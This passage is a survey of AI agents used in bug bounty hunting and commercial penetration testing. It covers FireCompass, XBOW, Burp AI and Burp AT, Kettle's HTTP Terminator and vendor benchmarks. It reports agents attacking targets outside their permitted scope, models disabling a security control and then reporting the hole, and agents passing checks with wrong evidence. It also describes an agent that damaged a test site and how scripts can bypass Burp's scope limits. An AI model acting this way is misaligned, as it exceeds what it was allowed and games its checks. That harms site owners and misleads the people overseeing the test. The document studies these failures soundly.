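| Not applicable | 6 | 4.0% |

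Programs accepted only 19 reports. Thacker and JD's counting method would give FireCompass a rate of 63%, which shows how much that method inflates results. FireCompass counts duplicates along with accepted reports and gets 51.3%.

FireCompass attributes the duplicates to speed. It paid for only one shift of human reviewers a day, so real findings waited in a queue while competitors reported the same flaws. This is plausible, and it means the human check that HackerOne requires had become a bottleneck. But slow review doesn't explain the 49 informative reports. A third of FireCompass's reports described something that programs didn't want to fix, though the company calls its agent precise because programs marked only 4% of reports not applicable.

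Shinobi, which was first on HackerOne's business leaderboard on August 10, says programs accepted more than 80% of its reports and closed the rest as duplicates. If so, none were closed as informative or not applicable. Shinobi's staff verified every finding and mostly submitted high and critical ones, which would help avoid such closures, but the company doesn't give the number of reports or explain how it counted pending ones. Its record is harder to trust than FireCompass's, which is less flattering.

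Thacker also tried FUZZ-E, an agent from the company Autonomous Cyber. HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* had described it in 2025 as an AI that "hacks together with you". In one overnight run in 2026, FUZZ-E found an XSS and an SSRF in a major open-source web framework and a file-reading flaw in an open-source shopping platform. The XSS earned $5,000 and the file-reading flaw $4,580, while the SSRF was a duplicate. The result is impressive because these targets had been heavily examined, but all three flaws were in software with public source code and belong to classes that software can confirm fairly easily. Thacker doesn't report how many other overnight runs found nothing.

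*Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, by a hacker called xclow3n, gives the clearest account of failure. The hacker compared four methods in just over a week, testing them on web servers and code libraries in a laboratory rather than on live sites.

| Method | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI looks for contradictions between internet standards and generates tests from them | 23 web servers | 55 findings, including 8 that an attacker could exploit through a realistic chain of servers |
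| Claude Opus directs two smaller, specially trained models | 12 XML parsers | 53 bugs and 147 suspicious behaviours, none worth reporting |
| AI forms hypotheses from the code and from past vulnerabilities | 7 libraries used for logging in | 12 of 38 hypotheses confirmed, all with little practical effect |
| A frontier model works through prepared research on past flaws and attack techniques | Several libraries for SAML, a standard for shared logins | From 1 useful finding in 18 to 14 confirmed flaws in 20 minutes |

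In the last row, which has the most informative comparison, the results depended mostly on how thoroughly people had already searched the target. The same researcher used the same model and method on two libraries. On a mature SAML library, 17 of 18 findings were noise. On a library that hadn't had a focused security review, the model found 14 real flaws, including two ways to log in as someone else.

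The XML parser bugs were real violations of the XML standard, but none of the programs xclow3n checked used the parsers in a way that made the bugs dangerous. The model could recognise odd behaviour but not tell whether it mattered. In the first experiment, the AI found the weaknesses in individual servers, but xclow3n worked out how to combine them into attacks. The models also sometimes switched off a security feature in the test setup and then reported the resulting hole, much as Cloudflare's agents did.

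Ethiack, which sells automated penetration tests, gives no outcome counts. In February, *The State of AI Powered Hacking in Early 2026* (Monteiro, 2026) listed what such products typically find without human help: access-control gaps, weak logins, default passwords, misconfigurations, simple SSRF and short chains of flaws. The list fits the later bounty records. Monteiro, Ethiack's chief executive, thought agents still struggled to keep track of long attacks and to know what was normal for a particular organisation.

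Ethiack's *Introducing the Hackian* compares the company's agent with people on a challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference. The agent found a remote code execution flaw that the organisers hadn't planned and no human participant had found. The article's author, who had attempted the same challenge, found more of the planted flags than the agent did, all through other classes of flaw. One challenge can't establish a general pattern, but it is a reason to record which flaws each side finds as well as how many.

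### What small operators spent and earned

Thacker and JD say they spend hundreds of dollars on tokens to find thousands in bounties. They don't report their total costs, earnings or hours of work. Their published list includes 11 bounties ranging from $240 to $7,500 and totaling $38,326. They also mention a $15,000 bounty for an account takeover, which brings the known total to about $53,000, and more reports are awaiting payment.

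The 126 findings earned an average of at least $420 each. XBOW had earned under $38 per report by mid-2025, but many of its reports went to unpaid programs, so the gap doesn't measure skill. Still, it suggests that two people can make a hackbot profitable by choosing paid programs and looking for serious flaws.

FireCompass spent about $5,000 a month on cloud services and AI, or roughly $15,000 for the quarter. That is about $790 for each of its 19 accepted reports, not counting the cost of the reviewers or of building the agent. It hasn't published how much it earned in bounties, so readers can't tell whether the experiment covered its costs. FireCompass compares the $5,000 with a junior tester's salary, but leaves out the cost of the people who checked the reports.

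According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the hacker Luke Stephens estimates that top hunters spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on tokens for frontier models. He worries that bug bounty hunting will become less accessible to talented people without money. Monteiro says the cost of the model depends on how many steps an agent takes, and that test environments and other tools often cost more than the model.

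YesWeHack's *‘AI a force multiplier not a replacement’, small vs large models* summarises an argument by the security researcher LiveOverflow that a small model may be a better buy than a large one. Suppose a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time, and a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the price. Ten runs of the small model would cost the same as one run of the large model and, if the runs were independent, would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of finding the flaw at least once. The runs aren't fully independent, because a small model that can't recognise a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time.

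PentesterLab describes a test in which Eddie Zhang had several systems look for an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Strix, an open-source hacking agent, missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on local hardware found it every time by reading the source code file by file. The local model used about twice as many tokens, but extra tokens cost little beyond electricity on hardware the operator already has. This method works only where the code is available, which rules out most live bounty targets.

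Bounties don't always reflect how far an attacker could have gone. In September 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reported that Hacktron AI had used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI. Hacktron compromised employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. Its $6,500 bounty was less than Thacker and JD received for a flaw in Gmail's limits on what connected software could do.

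### Thacker's forecasts and the missing failures

In *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends* (2025), Thacker estimated that hackbots could find maybe 1% of the vulnerabilities on a hardened live application, mostly "simple, single-step, easily verifiable bugs". He expected a good hacker with a hackbot to outperform almost everyone in volume by the end of that year, and thought the first team to do this well would report more than 500 real bugs in 2025.

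The forecast about timing was close. Thacker thinks it became feasible in December 2025 for any skilled hacker to run a hackbot at a profit. A funded company could find the 500 bugs, since XBOW had nearly done so by June. Thacker and JD found far fewer.

Nobody knows whether the 1% figure has changed, because it is a share of all the flaws on a site and bounty records contain only the flaws that someone found. The 126 findings came from many organisations, some of which had left entire services open without a login, so they may be poor evidence about hardened sites. The description of the bugs has become outdated faster than the figure, since the Google takeover needed a long chain of steps and many of the IDORs required two accounts and a judgment about who should see what.

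All of these operators chose to publish, and most had something to sell or a reputation to build. The programs' decisions on their reports are independent evidence, but the operators chose which totals to release, and Thacker and JD withheld the names of most affected companies. In early 2026, *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* asked why people were still hunting bugs if XBOW's success meant what the press had assumed, given how much models had improved since then.

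Hackers rarely publish accounts of unsuccessful systems. Belt is an exception. In *Studying LLM Workflows Until They Actually Find Cool Bugs*, Belt describes a hunting pipeline in detail and says at the outset that it has no public CVE or documented bounty yet. Without knowing how many others are in that position, we can't tell from the published successes what a typical hacker with a coding agent should expect to find.

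## AI in Burp Suite: from assistant features to testing agents

Thacker and JD built their hackbot around a general coding agent, while PortSwigger added AI to a tool that many web testers already use. The tester's browser traffic passes through Burp Suite Professional, which records every request and response. The tester can then edit and resend a request in Repeater, send many variations of it with Intruder, or start a scan. In March 2025 PortSwigger added models that help with single steps of this work, and in July 2026 it added an agent that can pursue a whole line of testing.

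### The five Burp AI features

*Welcome to the next generation of Burp Suite* (Coen, 2025) announced Burp AI with five features. All are optional, and customers pay for them with credits.

| Feature | What goes in | What the model decides | What ordinary code does | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Issue | A flaw that Burp Scanner has reported | Which tools to use, what to send and when to stop | Sends and logs the requests | Starts the task, can pause or end it, and checks the result |
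| Access-control filter | A possible access-control flaw from a scan | Whether it is a false positive | Detects the possible flaw and drops it if the model rejects it | Turns the filter on |
| Generated logins | The site's login page | Which fields to fill in and which buttons to press | Replays the steps during scans | Supplies the account |
| Explainer | Text highlighted in Repeater | What the text means and why it might matter | Passes the text to the model and shows the answer | Selects the text |
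| AI for extensions | A prompt from an add-on to Burp | The answer | Connects the add-on to the model; the add-on's own code uses the answer | Installs the add-on |

Explainer may mislead the tester with a wrong answer, but it sends nothing to the website, whereas Explore Issue launches real attacks. According to PortSwigger's *Exploring issues with AI* (2025), Explore Issue can try different exploits, write a working demonstration and look for ways to gain more privileges or reach more data. In the original version, the tester clicked a button to approve the whole task and could then follow each request in a log.

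AI-generated logins may matter more than they seem, given how much staying logged in helped Thacker and JD's hackbot. PortSwigger's *AI features (Burp AI)* (2026) says these logins eliminate "the possibility of human error", but the model can still click the wrong button and leave the scanner locked out.

The access-control filter deals with a problem that Burp Scanner can't solve by repeating a test: whether a page that anyone can open was meant to be public. Repetition helps when chance may have caused a signal, so the scanner repeats a test when something like a slow response suggests a flaw. Users can choose how often it does this, and more repeats mean fewer false positives but more missed flaws (PortSwigger, *Audit settings*, 2026).

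### One access-control finding, step by step

Suppose a company scans its online shop. The shop has a page that exports customers' orders, and only staff see the link to it.

1. Burp logs in with a generated login sequence and crawls the shop, then crawls it again without an account. The export page turns up only in the first crawl.
2. The scanner requests the page without logging in. The server answers "200 OK" instead of refusing, and a fixed rule marks this as a possible flaw.
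3. The AI filter judges whether the answer contains anything that strangers shouldn't see. If it is only a login form, the filter should reject the finding. (ARTEMIS, the agent in the university network test, made exactly this mistake.) If it is a list of names and addresses, the filter should let the finding through.
4. The scanner reports the flaw, and the tester clicks "Explore issue". The model might request another month's orders or check whether similar pages are open too. Burp sends the requests and logs them.
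5. The model writes a summary. The tester repeats the important request in Repeater, confirms that the data should be private and decides how serious the flaw is.

PortSwigger describes the filter only in outline, so the third step shows what the filter has to decide but not how the model does it. The feature began with unauthorised access flaws like this one, according to TheSecMaster's *Finding web application vulnerabilities with Burp AI*.

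A mistake in the third step is worse than one in the fourth. The filter runs before the scanner reports anything, so if it wrongly rejects a real flaw, the tester never sees it. When Explore Issue fails to exploit a real flaw, the tester can still examine the scanner's finding.

Burp Suite DAST, PortSwigger's scanner for whole organisations, handles doubtful findings more cautiously. *Viewing AI-enhanced scan results* (PortSwigger, 2026) describes a model that investigates a finding and labels it "issue confirmed" or "inconclusive". The scanner's original evidence stays in the report either way, and PortSwigger warns that an inconclusive finding may still be real. This avoids discarding real vulnerabilities unnoticed, but leaves people with more findings to check.

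### Burp AT: an agent with Burp's tools

PortSwigger released Burp AT as a public beta on July 27, 2026. The tester sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, whereas in Burp AI the tester picks a feature for each step. Hutchings (2026), in *Introducing Burp AT*, suggests asking the agent to read a site's JavaScript, find the addresses and workflows it refers to, and flag any that look sensitive or need no login.

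The tester works in tasks, which PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2026.7* (2026) defines as conversations about one area of testing. The tester can attach a recorded request or a scanner finding. The model then selects a tool, Burp runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. A task can split into several that run in parallel.

PortSwigger's *Tools* (2026) sorts the available tools into 11 groups. They cover sending and comparing requests, scanning, running Intruder, searching recorded traffic, and using Collaborator, a server that reveals blind flaws by detecting when a site contacts it. Like Thacker and JD's hackbot, the agent can also load skills. PortSwigger's researchers write the skills, and the company updates them for all customers.

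The company calls the tools deterministic, meaning they behave predictably every time, and says Burp AT therefore gives "consistent, repeatable results". That claim is reasonable for a single tool but too strong for a whole test, since the model may choose different steps in another run. Hughes (2026) makes a better argument for the tools in *From capable AI models to trusted security testing*. Burp's tools have for years handled the many special cases created by sessions, malformed traffic and the quirks of web protocols, so an agent that uses them can spend its effort on deciding what to test. This fits the evidence from XBOW and ARTEMIS that the software around a model strongly affects its results.

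When the agent finds a flaw, it records the requests and responses that support it, so the tester can reproduce the flaw without relying on the model's description. The tester does much of the work that XBOW's validators did.

### Which limits Burp enforces

Hughes argues that models "cannot be trusted to police themselves", because they can ignore instructions or misdescribe what they have done. He thinks adding a second model to supervise the first doesn't solve this, since both are unreliable in the same way, so Burp's ordinary code should enforce the limits.

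How far it does so depends on the settings. PortSwigger's *Configuring autonomy* (2026) describes three modes:

- In Manual mode, the tester decides for each tool whether the agent must ask first.
- In Smart mode, the default, Burp AT approves routine actions itself and asks about any that seem risky.
- In Autonomous mode, it asks only before using a few high-impact tools.

Smart mode uses AI to judge the risk, and PortSwigger warns that it may "act on something you'd rather it checked". The default setting therefore relies partly on the kind of supervision Hughes considers inadequate.

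In every mode, Burp blocks tools that the tester has switched off and asks before the agent adds a target to the scope or runs a script of its own. Tools that send web requests also check the scope before sending them.

Scripts are the main gap in the scope check because they can bypass it by contacting sites directly. The tester has to approve each script the agent writes, but this protects only testers who read and understand the script. Scripts that come with PortSwigger's skills can also bypass the check, and in Smart mode they run without approval. Hutchings's promise of "boundaries the model cannot bypass" is fully true for scope only when the tester disables the scripting tools.

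Burp's check covers only part of a bounty program's rules. It can keep an agent on the permitted addresses, but it can't detect a ban on automated testing, the kind of rule that got XBOW removed from one program.

Burp AT can also send requests that delete or change data if the tester allows it. By contrast, the AI investigation in Burp Suite DAST blocks DELETE and PUT requests, as well as database commands that could destroy data, and users can't turn this protection off, according to PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling* (2026).

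Privacy is also a concern for anyone testing a client's site. Burp AT sends requests and responses to PortSwigger and its AI providers, currently OpenAI and Anthropic, without removing passwords or personal data. PortSwigger's contracts forbid the providers from keeping the data or training on it, but PortSwigger stores the conversations and has no fixed date for deleting them. In March 2025, the company's description of Explore Issue said requests "are not stored".

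### Changes since July

PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2026.8* (2026) brought small improvements in August. Burp AT can now highlight the part of a response that supports a finding. The update also fixed a bug that could make the agent lose track of Collaborator interactions, and so lose the evidence for a blind flaw.

By December 2, PortSwigger had begun to merge the older features into the agent. Asking Burp to explain some text or explore a scanner finding now creates a Burp AT task, so the approval modes also apply to Explore Issue.

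PortSwigger also runs a version for companies on its own servers, which can test sites on a schedule. Unlike the desktop agent, this one can't change the scope or write its own scripts. It is less restricted in other ways, because some of its requests bypass the limits on traffic and its tests ignore "freeze windows", the periods in which a customer has paused scanning. A shop that pauses scans during its busiest week would have to stop these tests separately.

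PortSwigger's *Pricing* still labels the plans for individuals a public beta. The plans cost $19 to $249 a month on top of a Burp Suite Professional licence, which includes a small monthly allowance.

### Connecting outside agents

Testers can also let another company's agent operate Burp through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call other software. One extension for this is burp-ai-agent. *Releases · six2dez/burp-ai-agent* (six2dez, 2026) lists support for GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and a log of every prompt, response and MCP call.

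This gives testers a choice of model, which Burp AT doesn't offer. But Burp AT's approval modes don't apply to outside agents, which are restricted only by the extension and their own settings. James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, connected a coding agent to Turbo Intruder, a Burp tool that sends requests very quickly. In some configurations, his agents left their assigned target and tried to hack another that they had no permission to attack.

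### Can an agent invent new attacks?

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, an AI system that Kettle tested to see whether it could discover new attack techniques. He presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

Kettle chose HTTP desync attacks, a subject on which he is a leading expert. Many websites have a front-end server that passes visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers interpret the end of a request differently, part of an attacker's request can be added to the start of the next visitor's. The site may then send the attacker a response meant for someone else, perhaps with the details needed to take over that person's session. Kettle had studied these attacks for four years, so he could tell a new idea from an old one that looked new.

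Kettle first asked the best available models to come up with a technique that he had invented but never published. They never did when the question was general, but succeeded 5% of the time when it was narrower. He then added a related technique as inspiration, and the rate fell back to zero because the models copied the wrong part of it. When he repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of hint raised its success rate to 30%.

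Kettle concluded that he should give a model very little to imitate. He split 138 technical standards into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences and asked for attack ideas based on each. The system tried the resulting 30,000 different candidates on 30,000 websites whose bug bounty programs or VDPs allowed testing.

Ordinary code tested which ideas worked. It sent a normal request with a known response, then repeated it while sending a possible attack on a separate connection. If the normal request now got a different response, one visitor's traffic had affected another's. The check didn't depend on what the wrong response looked like, so it could detect kinds of desync that Kettle had never seen. It found about 700 vulnerable targets.

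The most productive idea worked on more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. It came from a line in a standard about how to handle responses. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that line.

The agents were much worse at turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Kettle calls the models' understanding of this "terrible", because even the strongest ones mistook normal server behaviour for proof. They also passed his checks with the wrong evidence, as XBOW's agents had. Kettle gradually moved the decision about whether an attack had worked into code that the agent couldn't edit, and eventually had no false positives. That result applies to one type of attack with a check built specially for it.

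Human direction mattered most when one discovery suggested another. Bugs in Kettle's own software produced some strange responses, and he changed the system to look for more like them. He directed every step, and the search led to a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server (CVE-2026-63078).

Kettle considers what he calls Shared-Parser Confusion one of the most significant results. Some servers use the same code to read requests and responses, so an attacker's request can trigger features meant only for responses. The AI made this connection, but only intermittently, and Kettle recognised its importance and checked it. He thinks neither he nor the AI would have found it alone.

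This is strong evidence that AI can contribute new ideas to security research. The affected companies' responses and the CVE show that flaws were real, though the judgment that the techniques were new is mostly Kettle's. The field also suited the method unusually well because it has thousands of pages of standards to draw on and a test that software can run by itself. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose subjects that are extremely difficult to evaluate automatically. PentesterLab thought the attacks were good but saw a bigger lesson in how Kettle divided the work among AI, ordinary code and a person.

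PortSwigger hasn't built the HTTP Terminator into Burp AT, so the 700 targets aren't evidence of how well Burp AT works. Kettle calls the HTTP Terminator unsuitable for a commercial product. Customers instead get selected discoveries through Burp AT's skills.

### How well do the products work?

As of early December 2026, neither PortSwigger nor any independent tester appears to have published a detection rate or false-positive rate for Burp AI or Burp AT, or a comparison with Burp Scanner alone. PortSwigger's *Burp AI capabilities* says the access-control filter lets the scanner detect such flaws "with significantly more accuracy" but gives no figure.

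A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough anyway, because customers need to know both how many false findings the filter removes and how many real ones it loses. Suppose a scan produces 100 possible access-control flaws, of which 10 are real. A filter that keeps nine real flaws and 18 false ones raises the share of correct findings from 10% to 33%. A filter that keeps five real flaws and five false ones raises it to 50% but discards half of the real flaws.

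A customer could measure this by scanning an application with known flaws, first with the filter on and then with it off. In *AI-Enhanced Attack Modules*, the rival company Rapid7 recommends this comparison for its own AI filter.

The most detailed test of any Burp AI feature is *Functional PoCs in less than a minute?*, an article on PortSwigger's blog by the penetration tester Julen Garrido Estévez (2026). He tested a later addition, Burp AI in Repeater, which lets a tester write a prompt about a particular request. He compared three ways of writing the prompt on two kinds of flaw, template injection and insecure deserialization. In insecure deserialization, a site trusts stored data that a visitor can alter, here a cookie that identified the user.

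| Flaw | Prompt | Requests | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template injection | Ordinary sentences | 18 | 44 seconds | Yes |
| Template injection | List of fields | 17 | 65 seconds | Yes |
| Template injection | JSON, a data format | 44 | 82 seconds | Yes |
| Insecure deserialization | Ordinary sentences | 6 | 96 seconds | Yes |
| Insecure deserialization | List of fields | 7 | 79 seconds | No |
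| Insecure deserialization | JSON | 20 | 95 seconds | No |

The two successes with prompts in ordinary sentences cost about €0.43 and €0.34. In the two failures, the model began to make things up. All three prompts described much the same work, so the wording alone may have determined whether the feature solved the second problem. With so few sessions, the difference could also be due to chance.

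Garrido Estévez had already found the suspicious input and told the model which flaw to look for. His test measures how well Burp AI confirms a tester's suspicion, which, as in BountyBench, is much easier than finding the flaw. The exercises came from PortSwigger's free training site, so a model may have seen solutions to them. The published results cover only exercises with a flaw, so they can't show how often the feature reports one that doesn't exist.

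The figures may also be out of date. PortSwigger chooses the models and can replace them without updating Burp, so the feature that Garrido Estévez tested in January may have behaved differently by December.

The best evidence for Burp AT is a single case from the closed beta, which Matykiewicz (2026) describes for PortSwigger in *How Burp AT helped expose whistleblower reports via a critical vulnerability*. Ray Huygen, a tester at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, had four days to test a client's site and found 66,000 lines of compressed JavaScript. He had no time to read them, so he asked Burp AT whether the code could lead to anything.

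The agent worked out that the site stored confidential whistleblower reports and protected each one with only a six-character code. Huygen then told it to guess codes with Intruder, which began returning reports. Earlier security tests had missed the flaw.

In this case, the agent did useful work that Huygen would otherwise have skipped. But the published account leaves out some details needed to judge the attack. If the codes used digits and letters of one case, about 2.2 billion would be possible. Guessing correctly within a few days would require a very high request rate, many stored reports, or predictable codes. One success also can't show how often Burp AT finds nothing or sends a tester after a false lead. Huygen says he feels ten times as productive, but neither he nor PortSwigger measured it.

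Geoff Walton, a tester at the security company TrustedSec, calls Burp's AI features "nothing short of fantastic" for general web testing in *LLMHaxor Update* (2026), but reports no measurements. He still maintains a small tool of his own because some clients make him work on their computers, without internet access or under rules about where data may go. PortSwigger's models run only on outside servers, so he may not be able to use them on those jobs.

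## Other commercial scanners and autonomous penetration tests

Burp's AI features assist a professional tester, while other companies sell software that performs the whole penetration test. A customer enters a web address and some login details and receives a report within hours or days. The products differ in how much of the work a model does. Some are conventional scanners that use a model for a few awkward steps, some have an agent follow up on a scanner's findings, and some leave the whole test to agents.

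### Scanners that use a model for a few steps

Burp AI's generated logins and access-control filter, like Rapid7's AI filter, add AI to scanners that still detect flaws with fixed rules. These products therefore mostly cover the same classes of flaw that scanners always have, such as injection and XSS. Vendors usually charge extra for the AI on top of the scanner licence, as PortSwigger does with credits.

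Scanners can confirm findings without a language model. Invicti, which Gartner describes as a combination of the security companies Netsparker, Acunetix and Kondukto, is best known for "proof-based scanning". According to Comptech Lab, when Invicti's scanner finds a possible flaw, it builds and runs a safe exploit to check. For a possible SQL injection, the exploit might read the database's version number. XBOW's validators work on the same principle, and both have difficulty with access control.

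A model that only reads a scanner's results doesn't remove that difficulty, because testing access control may require logging in as several users, as Invicti notes.

### Agents that follow up a scanner's findings

In April 2026, the London company Intruder released an agent that investigates individual findings from its scanner by trying to exploit each one as a human tester would. The agent covers injection, attacks that run in a visitor's browser, and information leaks. The scanner subscription includes the agent.

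This design can reduce false alarms, but an agent that only checks the scanner's list can't find flaws the scanner missed. Suppose a site has 20 flaws and the scanner produces 40 findings, 8 of them real. A perfect agent would remove all 32 false alarms, but the customer still wouldn't learn about the other 12 flaws.

Invicti's Agentic Pentest, announced in July 2026, tries to avoid this by running its scanner and its agents at the same time. The scanner passes pages to the agents in batches as it discovers them, and the agents send new links back. In an example from Invicti (2026), a SQL injection agent concentrates on addresses whose inputs look like database filters. Agents can also use Invicti's network of outside sensors to detect blind flaws, much as Burp's agent uses Collaborator. A separate agent looks for business logic flaws and attacks that combine several weaknesses.

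Software can confirm most of the vulnerability classes in Invicti's launch announcement: SQL and NoSQL injection, remote code execution, XSS, SSRF, XXE, insecure deserialization and path traversal. According to Invicti's *Maximize security, not tokens*, the product reports a flaw only after confirming that it is exploitable. That should keep false positives low, but it also leaves out real flaws that the product couldn't exploit. Violations of business rules are harder to confirm, and Invicti's launch material doesn't explain how the product confirms them.

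### Agents that run the whole test

Amazon's AWS Security Agent, now part of AWS Continuum, runs such a test in stages. A model finds the login page and signs in. Conventional scanners then map the application, and another scanner reads the source code if the customer has supplied it. Agents work through a fixed list of tasks for each kind of flaw. A planning agent then uses their findings to create new tasks specific to the application. AWS's example is combining an IDOR with a login bypass. The final report contains only findings that passed AWS's mix of code-based and model-based checks.

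Customers must prove they control a domain before they can test it with AWS's penetration testing product, according to the company's *Enable penetration test*. AWS says the product covers business logic flaws as well as the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the main web security risks.

Intruder moved to whole penetration tests in July 2026. Its agents work from source code, so customers have to connect their repository. XBOW's service, the company's focus since August 2025, can use source code but doesn't require it.

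HackerOne sells the same agents in two forms. "Continuous Testing" is fully automatic, while "Agentic Pentest" adds human testers from HackerOne's community. *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest* lists injection, XSS, access control, misconfiguration, business logic and supply-chain flaws. The agents can start with little information, but HackerOne says that giving them source code and documentation reduces false positives.

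Bugcrowd's Savant Pathseeker, launched in early access on July 28, 2026, continuously tests web applications and their APIs. Each finding comes with a reproducible exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026). Bugcrowd promises less coverage than its rivals, describing the product as a way "to find common flaws". It provides a switch that stops a test immediately.

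Some vendors keep people in the process. At Cobalt, human testers review the agents' plans and enforce the scope, according to *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Prices vary much more than the descriptions do. The table includes Aikido, a security company whose product also runs the whole test.

| Product | Source code | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invicti Agentic Pentest | Optional | At most $500 per test |
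| AWS Security Agent | Optional | $50 per task-hour, typically about $1,200 per test |
| Intruder | Required | $3,500 per test, or $12,000 for four |
| XBOW | Optional | $4,000 or $8,000 per test |
| Aikido | Optional | $4,000 for a standard test; other sizes from $960 to over $30,000 |

Task-hours are the combined working time of all the AWS agents running a test. The $1,200 that AWS News (2026) gives for a typical full test buys 24 task-hours, which 12 agents working at once could finish in two hours. AWS (2026) added a spending limit in August. If a customer sets it to 20 task-hours, the bill can't exceed $1,000, but a test that needs 24 will stop early. A short list of findings could then result from the limit rather than the site's security.

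A vendor that charges a flat price saves money by ending the test sooner, and a customer who pays by the hour also pays for the time an agent spends on unproductive work. Under either pricing model, the customer can't directly see how thoroughly the agents searched.

### What the accuracy claims rest on

HackerOne advertises "88% fix-verified accuracy", more than twice what a model achieves alone. Agarwal writes in *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS* that the figure comes from HackerOne's own benchmark and the comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark uses public practice applications, HackerOne's internal tests, custom applications with planted flaws, and recreations of real flaws. HackerOne also runs the agents alongside human tests for customers who agree to it.

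Agarwal doesn't define "fix-verified" or say what the 88% measures. It could be the share of known flaws that the agents found, or the share of their findings that were correct. The second reading is hard to reconcile with his statement that the agents "reduced noise to zero", since 12% of the findings would have been wrong. He also doesn't report results separately for public applications, whose flaws a model may have learned from its training data.

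AWS's agent scored 80% on CVE Bench without instructions or a grader, but AWS noticed that the model recognised some of the software. In one log, the agent identified a version of a WordPress plugin and named its known vulnerability before testing anything. To check whether prior knowledge had raised the score, AWS repeated the test with a model trained before the benchmark's release, and the rate fell to 65%.

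The drop from 80% to 65% is a difference of six of the 40 flaws. Memory may not explain all of it, because the older model was probably also worse at hacking. Remembering published flaws helps when a customer runs outdated software, but it can't reveal a mistake in code that the customer wrote. The 65% figure is more relevant to finding those mistakes, although the benchmark contains only critical flaws that someone had already found.

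AWS also warns that two runs on the same application can produce different findings, and suggests combining the results of several runs. Three typical runs, at $1,200 each, would cost about as much as one test from Intruder or XBOW.

Invicti's announcements contain no detection or false-positive rate for Agentic Pentest. Security On Screen's *Invicti tops in independent DAST benchmark tests* reports that the company won a 2026 comparison of DAST scanners by the testing firm Miercom, but that comparison doesn't measure what the new agents add.

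A buyer also needs to know whether a specialised product finds more than an ordinary coding agent would. The scanner company Escape tested this in April 2026 on Duck Store, an application that it had built with 20 known flaws. daily.dev's summary gives the results:

| Tool | Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Not given | 15 |
| Claude, without a specialised product | Opus 4.6 | 14 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 |
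| Shannon | DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 |
| Strix | DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 |

Escape designed the test, and its own tool came first by one flaw. Escape's *Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools* reports that each tool ran only once, so that lead means little. Claude also finished in ten minutes, while the specialised tools took four to six hours. The differences in results among the three tools that used the same model are harder to dismiss. They fit the evidence from ARTEMIS that the surrounding software matters a great deal, but two of the three found less than half as many flaws as Claude did with no special software. Claude used a different model from those tools, so the test can't show whether their software helped or hindered them.

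### XBOW and Aikido on the same two applications

The best outside test of these products covers XBOW and Aikido. In March and April 2026, the security consultancy Doyensec bought a $4,000 test from each company for each of two open-source applications (Carettoni and Trummer, *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*). The researchers randomly picked Fider, a site for collecting users' suggestions, and Photoview, a photo gallery, from a list of 442 applications. They checked every finding by hand.

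| Result | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings in Fider | 17 of 19 | 24 of 25 |
| Real findings in Photoview | 32 of 32 | 7 of 7 |
| Real findings in total | 49 of 51 (96%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Correct severity ratings, among real findings | 34 of 49 (69%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Both products were very accurate about whether a flaw existed, much more so than Thacker and JD's hackbot, which had a 60% false-positive rate after they added their validation bot. However, the hackbot worked on live sites without source code, while Doyensec gave both companies the code.

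The products were worse at judging whether a flaw mattered. Doyensec changed 25 severity ratings, 23 of which had been too high. Eight of each product's real findings had no meaningful impact, judging by the severity totals Aikido published. XBOW had labelled five of its eight as informational, while Aikido had rated all eight of its own above informational. A bug bounty program would probably have closed such findings as informative, as programs did with a fifth of XBOW's HackerOne reports.

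Aikido's lead in total findings comes entirely from Photoview. XBOW found more in Fider, but seven of its findings there had the same cause. Counting those seven as one would leave XBOW with 18 findings in Fider to Aikido's 17, though Doyensec didn't check Aikido's findings for repeats in the same way. With only two applications, a different random draw could have put either company ahead.

The two lists had little in common. Doyensec matched only three findings in Fider and four in Photoview, so XBOW missed 42 of Aikido's 49 real findings and Aikido missed 24 of XBOW's 31. Carettoni and Trummer suspected that a closer look would reveal more matches, so the counts of missed findings are probably too high. Even so, a clean result from either product would be weak evidence that a site was secure. Doyensec did not try to count all the flaws, so both products may have missed others.

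One of the flaws that XBOW missed, which Doyensec rated critical, let an outsider take over a Fider account without logging in. The test setup may have contributed to the miss. XBOW's service accepted only one user account, and its support staff recommended using an administrator's. Doyensec then had to exclude some of Fider's pages to keep the test running, and thought this might have made XBOW miss login flaws. Aikido tested with both administrator and ordinary user accounts.

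XBOW's agent had caused those problems itself. It locked itself out by changing Fider's login settings, and later deleted its own test account. The server also stopped responding twice, probably because it had run out of resources. By then the test had created over 4,000 database entries and made Fider send more than 4,800 emails. Doyensec had left the speed limits at their default settings. Nobody was harmed because this was a test copy, but the same behaviour on a company's live site would have been a serious incident, which supports Waisman's advice to test before release.

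Aikido finished testing Fider in under nine hours. XBOW took six days, including the interruptions, and delivered its report five days later. The report's totals for its findings were inconsistent, and Doyensec couldn't tell whether this was a software error or someone had added findings by hand. So it is unclear how much human work the "autonomous" test included.

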